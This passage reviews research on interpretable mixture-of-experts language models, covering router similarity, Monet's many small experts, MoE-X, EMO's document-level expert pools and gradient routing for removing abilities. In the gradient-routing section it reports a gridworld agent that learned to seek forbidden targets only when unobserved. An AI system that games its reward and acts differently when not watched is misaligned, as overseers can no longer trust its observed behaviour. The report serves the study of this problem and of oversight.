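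Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make a more basic objection. The router only multiplies a token's list of numbers, $h$, by a matrix, $P$, to get a score for each expert. For two tokens, the scores can differ by at most

$$\|Ph_1 - Ph_2\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

so tokens with similar lists must get similar scores. (They prove a tighter version that takes account of the directions in which real activations vary.) The router therefore inherits whatever notion of similarity the model already has, and that may not match a person's. Tokens with very different lists can still go to the same expert, which makes it harder to work backwards from an expert to a meaning.

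In their main example, they ran solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 models, through three mixtures of experts. They compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each solution. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. So the way a solution was written affected the routing about as much as the problem did. This is a reason to be wary of claims about single problems, but it doesn't show that the models lack maths experts, because every text compared was about maths.

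The researchers also found that routing can change between processing a prompt and generating an answer. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost exactly the same experts until the model began generating its answer. When the researchers kept 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model predicted the text of prompts on four different topics nearly as well as before, but it became much worse at predicting answers. Testing only on prompts would therefore have missed the removed experts' role in producing answers.

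Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that gpt-oss-20b's late layers are already preparing the opening words of its answer, which are much the same whatever the question. They didn't see a similar effect in ERNIE, a model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

### A standing committee

This may also affect the strongest claim against specialisation, which comes from *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. For each domain, they found the experts with the highest average router weights in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then compared pairs of domains, dividing the number of top experts both shared by the number that were top experts for either. The result averaged 0.87 in all three models. For two sets of eight experts, sharing seven gives 0.78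 and sharing all eight gives 1, so two domains such as law and biology typically had nearly the same top experts.

They call this group a standing committee. They think its members handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it supply knowledge of particular subjects. DeepSeek-V2-Lite developed a committee too, even though its two shared experts, which run on every token, should have freed the others to specialise.

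By default, though, they recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same few words whatever the subject, and by then the model may be about to output a letter such as A or B. A committee found there could be a group of experts for answering multiple-choice questions. Zhuo and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a large body of text and found the work spread across more experts. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ten experts that dominated the most latents accounted for only 20% of all cases of dominance, and every expert dominated at least 224 latents. However, their measure counts rare features as much as common ones, so it would tend to understate the role of a small group that handles common grammar.

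### Paths instead of experts

If single experts have several functions, a combination of experts might be easier to label. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) follows a token through all 48 mixture-of-experts layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and records the top expert in each layer as the token's path. It compares 500 paths for the colon, which differ depending on whether the colon marks a type in Python, introduces a list or explanation, or separates hours from minutes. The token is the same in all three cases, so its context must determine the path.

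Paths are probably more specific than experts, since each added layer divides the tokens further. With 128 experts per layer, three layers allow about two million paths. Nobody could label them all, and many would be too rare to label reliably. Paths would be useful as modules only if they fell into a manageable number of groups, and if changing one token's path changed the model's behaviour in the way one would predict from the label. Models designed for inspection instead give each layer so many experts that each expert may need to do only one job.

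## Mixture-of-experts models designed to be inspected

An expert in a standard mixture-of-experts model often learns several unrelated tasks. To try to prevent this, some researchers add many more experts or limit how many neurons are active inside each one. Others make all the tokens in a document share a small pool of experts, or decide before training which data each part of the network may learn from.

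### A quarter of a million experts per layer

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts in every layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With so many, each expert could in principle handle something as narrow as the names of US states.

The difficulty is storing them. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 hidden neurons and reads a list of 2,048 numbers. If every expert had its own weights, one layer would need 262,144 × 2 × 16 × 2,048 ≈ 17 billion of them. Monet instead stores 512 input halves $U_i$ (the weights leading into the hidden neurons) and 512 output halves $V_j$ (the weights leading out), and makes an expert from any pair:

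$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

Since 512 × 512 = 262,144, about 34 million weights are enough for all the experts in a layer. Four times as many experts would need only twice as many weights.

The router scores the two kinds of half separately, and an expert's weight is the product $a_i b_j$ of its two scores. Suppose the router picks input halves 3 and 7 with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and output halves 5 and 9 with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Then four experts run, with weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. Because the weights are products, their combined output simplifies to

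$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j V_j\,\sigma(U_i x) = \Big(\sum_j b_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

so the layer can blend the input halves, blend the output halves and never compute the experts one by one.

This keeps the parameter count low, but the 262,144 experts are combinations of shared halves, so they are much less separate than the experts in a standard mixture. Expert (3, 5) has the same hidden neurons as expert (3, 9) and 510 others. The router also can't pick experts (3, 5) and (7, 9) without picking (3, 9) and (7, 5) too. Monet loosens this restriction by making several independent sets of choices for each token (eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model). But removing an expert still removes only one pairing, and both of its halves remain in use in other experts.

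Park and colleagues also tried splitting the experts lengthwise, so that each half supplies half of an expert's hidden neurons and half of its output. In both versions, one extra loss spreads the work evenly to prevent module collapse, and another pushes the router to score one choice well above the others. To save computation, the model uses the same router choices for four layers in a row, so each numbered expert is four experts in neighbouring layers that always run together. In sample output on Park and colleagues' code page, seven tokens each activated between 11 and 102 experts.

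*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (Oldfield and colleagues, 2024) also uses factorisation, which builds large tables of weights from smaller ones, to make many specialised experts practical. But according to Park and colleagues, its parameter count still grows in proportion to the number of experts.

### What Monet costs

Park and colleagues trained dense models with the LLaMA architecture on the same 100 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt.

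| Size, dense | Size, Monet | Dense | Monet, input and output halves | Monet, lengthwise halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 850 million | 46.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

The lengthwise version loses a point or less, or at most 1.7 points with five examples in the prompt. Monet also has slightly more parameters than the dense models, and the 1.4-billion model needs about 8% more computation. These drawbacks are small for such an unusual design. However, a standard mixture of experts usually beats a dense model that does the same amount of computation. Park and colleagues didn't train a standard mixture on the same data, so we don't know how much performance Monet loses by making its experts so small.

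### Removing a subject or a programming language

To test whether the experts hold separate knowledge, Park and colleagues assigned experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 14 subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability of choosing that expert was at least twice as high in that subject as in any other. They then removed the experts for one subject at a time, which averaged 2.2% of all experts.

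Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average on the chosen subject and by only about 0.2 on the others. The drop on the chosen subject ranged from 5.5 points for chemistry to 0.8 for law and 0.4 for the catch-all category "other". Engineering has only 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points amounts to six more wrong answers. The model started at about 35% on an exam where guessing gives 25%, so the removals typically took away between a quarter and a third of its lead over guessing. The rest of its knowledge of a subject must have been in experts that the rule didn't select.

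Park and colleagues report more collateral damage in the models they compared with Monet, but they did not remove equal amounts from each model. The rule they used for Monet selected 6% of the dense model's neurons for each subject, nearly three times the share it selected in Monet. It selected no experts in OLMoE, so they removed the most active expert for each subject instead.

The results for programming languages are much clearer. Park and colleagues trained another 1.4-billion-parameter model on code and again removed the experts for one language at a time. They measured the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points.

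| Language removed | Share of experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 3.4% | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 5.2% | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 3.1% | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 4.1% | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | −9.1 | −1.4 |

The experts are clearly necessary for something specific to their language, but that may not be knowledge of how to program in it. When Park and colleagues removed the Python experts and gave the model the beginning of a Python function, it continued one example with a shell script that starts a web server and another with a C-style main function. These outputs look more like a failure to recognise which language to write in than a failure to program in Python. Either failure would produce the drop in the table, and "Python expert" would be a fair label in both cases, although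 the experts would be doing quite different jobs.

JavaScript has by far the most experts, yet removing them causes the smallest drop. Perhaps the remaining experts can handle much of the JavaScript because its syntax resembles that of Java and C++. The number of experts that prefer a kind of input is a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

Removing experts to prevent toxic text worked less cleanly. Park and colleagues selected experts whose router probabilities rose with the toxicity of the text, and sampled 25 continuations of each toxic prompt. Before removal, 93% of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 77% without changing the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56%, but the average score fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. So if a particular group of experts is responsible for toxic text, this method doesn't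 find all of them.

### How pure the small experts are

As evidence that each expert has one meaning, Park and colleagues show the tokens for which the router gave that expert the most weight. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" and another to "Bay" in "Bay Area". This suggests that the router uses a token's context as well as its spelling.

Some labels fit less well than they first appear to. Only three of the ten examples for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Bay". The other seven are "Water", mostly in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority" and "South Florida Water Management". "Regional public bodies" might be a better label, though it would miss the Bay Area itself. The expert labelled "chemical compounds" responds to sulphur dioxide but also to products called "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", so "letters followed by a number" may describe it better.

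Park and colleagues also had a chat version of the model describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the descriptions included a "thin, flexible, and protective membrane", which is in roughly the right area of biology but doesn't describe cartilage. They acknowledge that they have only examples of this method and haven't measured its accuracy. The examples also come from each expert's strongest activations, which Lasy and colleagues found to be a poor guide to experts in standard models.

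### Sparse activity inside each expert

An expert can also be hard to interpret because too many of its neurons are active at once. MoE-X, the design in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), is designed to reduce the number of active neurons in two ways.

The simpler change is to use ReLUs in the experts. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, which rarely gives exactly zero. If a neuron's weighted sum is −1, GELU gives about −0.16, so the neuron still affects the output. A ReLU gives 0, so a person can ignore the neuron for that token.

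MoE-X also changes the routing rule to favour experts with the fewest active neurons. If a token would activate 400 neurons in one expert and 30 in another of the same size, the new rule gives the second a higher score. On 5,000 sentences, the correlation between the router's score and the number of active neurons was stronger than −0.95, while a standard router often incorrectly identified which experts were sparse.

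The paper tests these changes on a mixture-of-experts model that learned chess and runs two of its eight experts at a time. Chess is convenient because the board position gives a known set of features to look for. Coverage measures how well the best single feature in the model detects each property of the board. Reconstruction measures how well one can recover the whole board from features that reliably indicate something about it. Higher is better for both scores.

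| Activation function | Routing rule | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |

The ReLUs greatly improved reconstruction but slightly lowered coverage. With GELU, the new routing rule made almost no difference to reconstruction and lowered coverage further. The paper reports that the rule helps when the experts use ReLUs. This makes sense because counting active neurons is more meaningful when inactive ones are exactly zero.

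The strong correlation shows that the router works as intended, but having few active neurons doesn't guarantee that they are easy to understand. A neuron that seldom fires can still respond to two unrelated things if both are rare. The advantage may also be smaller over standard mixtures than over dense models, because single neurons in ordinary experts already looked fairly readable in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

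### One pool of experts for each document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) leaves the design of the experts unchanged but restricts which of them a token may use. The tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, so EMO routes them all to experts from one shared pool. It uses no document labels and does not specify what each pool is for.

Consider a layer with four experts, A to D, where the pool holds two and each token uses one. With invented router probabilities, three tokens from a document about kidneys might go through it like this:

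| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | D | A |
| kidney | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | A |
| filters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | B | B |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | | |

1. The router computes its probabilities for every token, as usual.
2. EMO averages them over the document and puts the experts with the highest averages, A and B, in the pool.
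3. It sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. For "the", A and B now have 0.67 and 0.33.
4. Each token uses its best expert from the pool.

In a standard model, expert D could specialize in words like "the". In EMO, expert A has to process "the" in medical documents, and a different expert may have to process it in football documents. Training therefore pushes each group of experts to learn some grammar along with its subject, which should make the group more useful by itself.

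EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that always runs, and eight are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard mixture with the same architecture on a trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion.

The usual penalty for uneven use of experts would conflict with the shared pool, because it is calculated over only a few documents at a time. EMO measures usage over many more documents, so different documents can use different experts.

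The size of the pool also mattered. In a shorter training run with the pool fixed at 32 experts, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU using 32 experts but only 33.6% using all of them. Choosing the pool size at random for each document raised these scores to 37.0% and 38.1%.

### Can a group of experts work alone?

For each MMLU subject area, Wang and colleagues kept only the experts with the highest average router probabilities on a small set of questions. One question, with its worked examples, was enough to choose a good group. The table shows the scores without further training. The "late EMO" column is for a standard model that used document pools only in the final 50 billion tokens. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems.

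| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Late EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% | 6.9% |

With 32 experts kept, EMO loses 1.4 points on MMLU, while the standard model loses about 10. With 16, the losses are about 3 and 15 points, which leaves the standard model close to chance. A more elaborate method of selecting experts didn't restore its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues kept only eight experts and gave the models maths problems, EMO still wrote coherent sentences, but the standard model produced strings of digits.

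The test rather favours EMO, which, unlike the standard model, was trained to work with a limited pool of experts. Practice can't be the whole explanation, though, because performance quickly fell to chance when the researchers kept experts at random, which shows that the group has to contain the right ones. The late version is also encouraging, because it suggests that developers could make an existing mixture more modular without starting again.

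As a full model, EMO scored 0.4 points higher than the standard mixture on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model. The deficits are small but probably real, because the shorter runs on 130 billion tokens show the same pattern.

### What the groups contain

To find out what the groups have in common, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they corresponded to health and wellness, US politics and elections, news reporting, and reviews of films, music and books. One cluster held the first token of every document, where the model had no context yet to indicate the subject.

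Training forces tokens from the same document to end up together, so it is more informative that separate documents on the same subject use similar experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with 20 million web documents already labelled with one of 24 subjects. They averaged the router probabilities for each subject and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two subjects use the experts in the same proportions. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model, but most scored below 0.4 in EMO, particularly in its later layers.

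The names of the clusters are less certain. An AI model wrote them, and the paper doesn't report how accurately they predict which tokens fall in each cluster. The groups of experts are also large. A quarter of the experts in this model contains more than 3 billion parameters, so a person can use the label "health" to decide where to look, but not to understand how the model reaches a diagnosis.

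The experiment also tests only whether a group of experts is sufficient. Nobody removed the health experts to check whether the rest of the model got worse at health questions. It might not have, because a biology group could hold much of the same knowledge. Monet's tests show that some experts are necessary for writing Python, but not that those experts are sufficient.

One result does suggest that the groups divide up the model's knowledge. On MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects, small groups of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues argue that this is to be expected if each group has its own speciality. They left this category out of their average MMLU scores, which is reasonable for a test of specialised groups but makes those averages look a little better.

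### Deciding where the network learns

A trainer can also assign a job to part of a network before training begins. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by restricting which parts of the network can learn from certain data. For each training example, the trainer supplies a mask $m$ of ones and zeros for a layer's activations $a$. The layer then passes on

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

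where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient, the signal that tells the weights how to change. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask has no effect on the network's prediction. It affects only learning. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 5 and the mask is (1, 0), the next layer still receives 3 and 5, but only the weights leading into the first neuron learn from that example.

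Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. Digits from 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and digits from 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This result was not guaranteed, because a network trained on one set of digits normally compresses the other set quite well too.

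In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the word "California" to a single entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers. The words most closely tied to that entry also included "Sacramento", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida", which the researchers hadn't routed. Adding a constant to the entry made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption". They suggest that routing creates a useful feature in the chosen region, and that this feature is also active on related, unlabelled examples. Because the feature improves predictions on those examples, training would then push the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

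### Removing an ability

Absorption matters most when a trainer wants to remove an ability but can't label all the data that teach it. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model that learned to write children's stories, treating stories about forests and trees as the unwanted data. They added extra neurons, routed parts of the forest stories to those neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons.

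When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also worked better than a mixture with one expert for forest stories and another for everything else. In that mixture, the unlabelled forest stories trained the wrong expert. The extra neurons avoid this problem because they take part in every prediction and can absorb what the model learns from the unlabelled stories. When every forest story had a label, leaving them out of training made the ability hardest to restore.

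Performance on the other stories also got worse, and it fell further as the researchers routed more data. They also tested removal on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words from a sensitive field of biology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. They then trained the model briefly on general web text and tried to restore the lost knowledge with two documents from the field. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose from its level before the removal.

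| Text | Right after removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Target field | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Target field, without the 20 words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Right after the removal, the model's predictions worsened more on general text than on text from the target field, so the deleted neurons had also contributed a lot to predicting general text. Further training repaired most of the damage to both. The remaining loss increase of 0.182 means the model typically assigns the right next word in the target field about 17% less probability than before, compared with 3% less for general text. The increase is almost as large excluding the 20 routed words, so the model lost more than the ability to predict those words.

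Repairing any damage with general text might produce some of the difference, since general text contains little of the target field. A useful control would be to delete the same number of ordinary neurons and then apply the same training. A higher prediction loss also doesn't show whether the model can still answer important questions about the field. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on which data the trainer routes, where, and how strongly.

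### Assigned and discovered jobs

The same method can give the experts in a mixture specific jobs. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. They wanted it to reach only diamonds, but it could earn its reward at either target when unobserved. If they rewarded or punished it only when they could see which target it had reached, it learned to avoid ghosts when observed and head for nearby ghosts when unobserved.

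They therefore gave the agent two experts. Whenever they could see the result, they trained only one expert on diamonds and only the other on ghosts, and the gate learned to favour the matching expert. After training, they used the diamond expert alone. With checks on 5% of the targets, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many checks. This method divides the task between experts as the 1991 mixtures did, but the trainer, rather than competition between experts, determines what each expert learns from.

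Whoever labels the diamond expert already knows what it was trained for, whereas Park and colleagues had to guess what their experts did from examples. But an assigned label describes the data that shaped a region, and it may not match what the region ended up doing. The entry for California also learned about Texas, and the neurons for sensitive biology were also important for ordinary web text. The module names in neural module networks had a similar weakness.

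Assigning jobs to experts also requires someone to think of each job beforehand. That is practical for a short list of dangerous abilities but not for 262,144 experts, and it can't reveal an ability nobody expected. EMO is a compromise in which the documents determine the groups and a person only has to name them. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier designs with one expert per labelled subject needed labels for all the training text and couldn't easily adapt to other subjects.

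Unlike the loss that rewards separate clusters, EMO and gradient routing make different parts of the network learn from different data. This is probably why their groups have recognisable subjects.

Knowledge can still overlap. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to know to misuse it, so it may be impossible to remove one without damaging the other. The problem could be worse in a large model, which has more ways to work out a missing fact from what remains. The models in these experiments are too small to show whether it is. Park and colleagues removed experts only from models with 1.4 billion parameters, and Cloud and colleagues went no higher than 0.7 billion, while some mixtures of experts now have more than a trillion. Even EMO, the largest model in these experiments, gets most MMLU questions wrong.

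Wang and colleagues have released both EMO and the matching standard model, so other researchers could run the missing removal test. They would remove the health experts, measure how much performance drops on health and on every other subject, and then find how many medical documents it takes to restore the ability.
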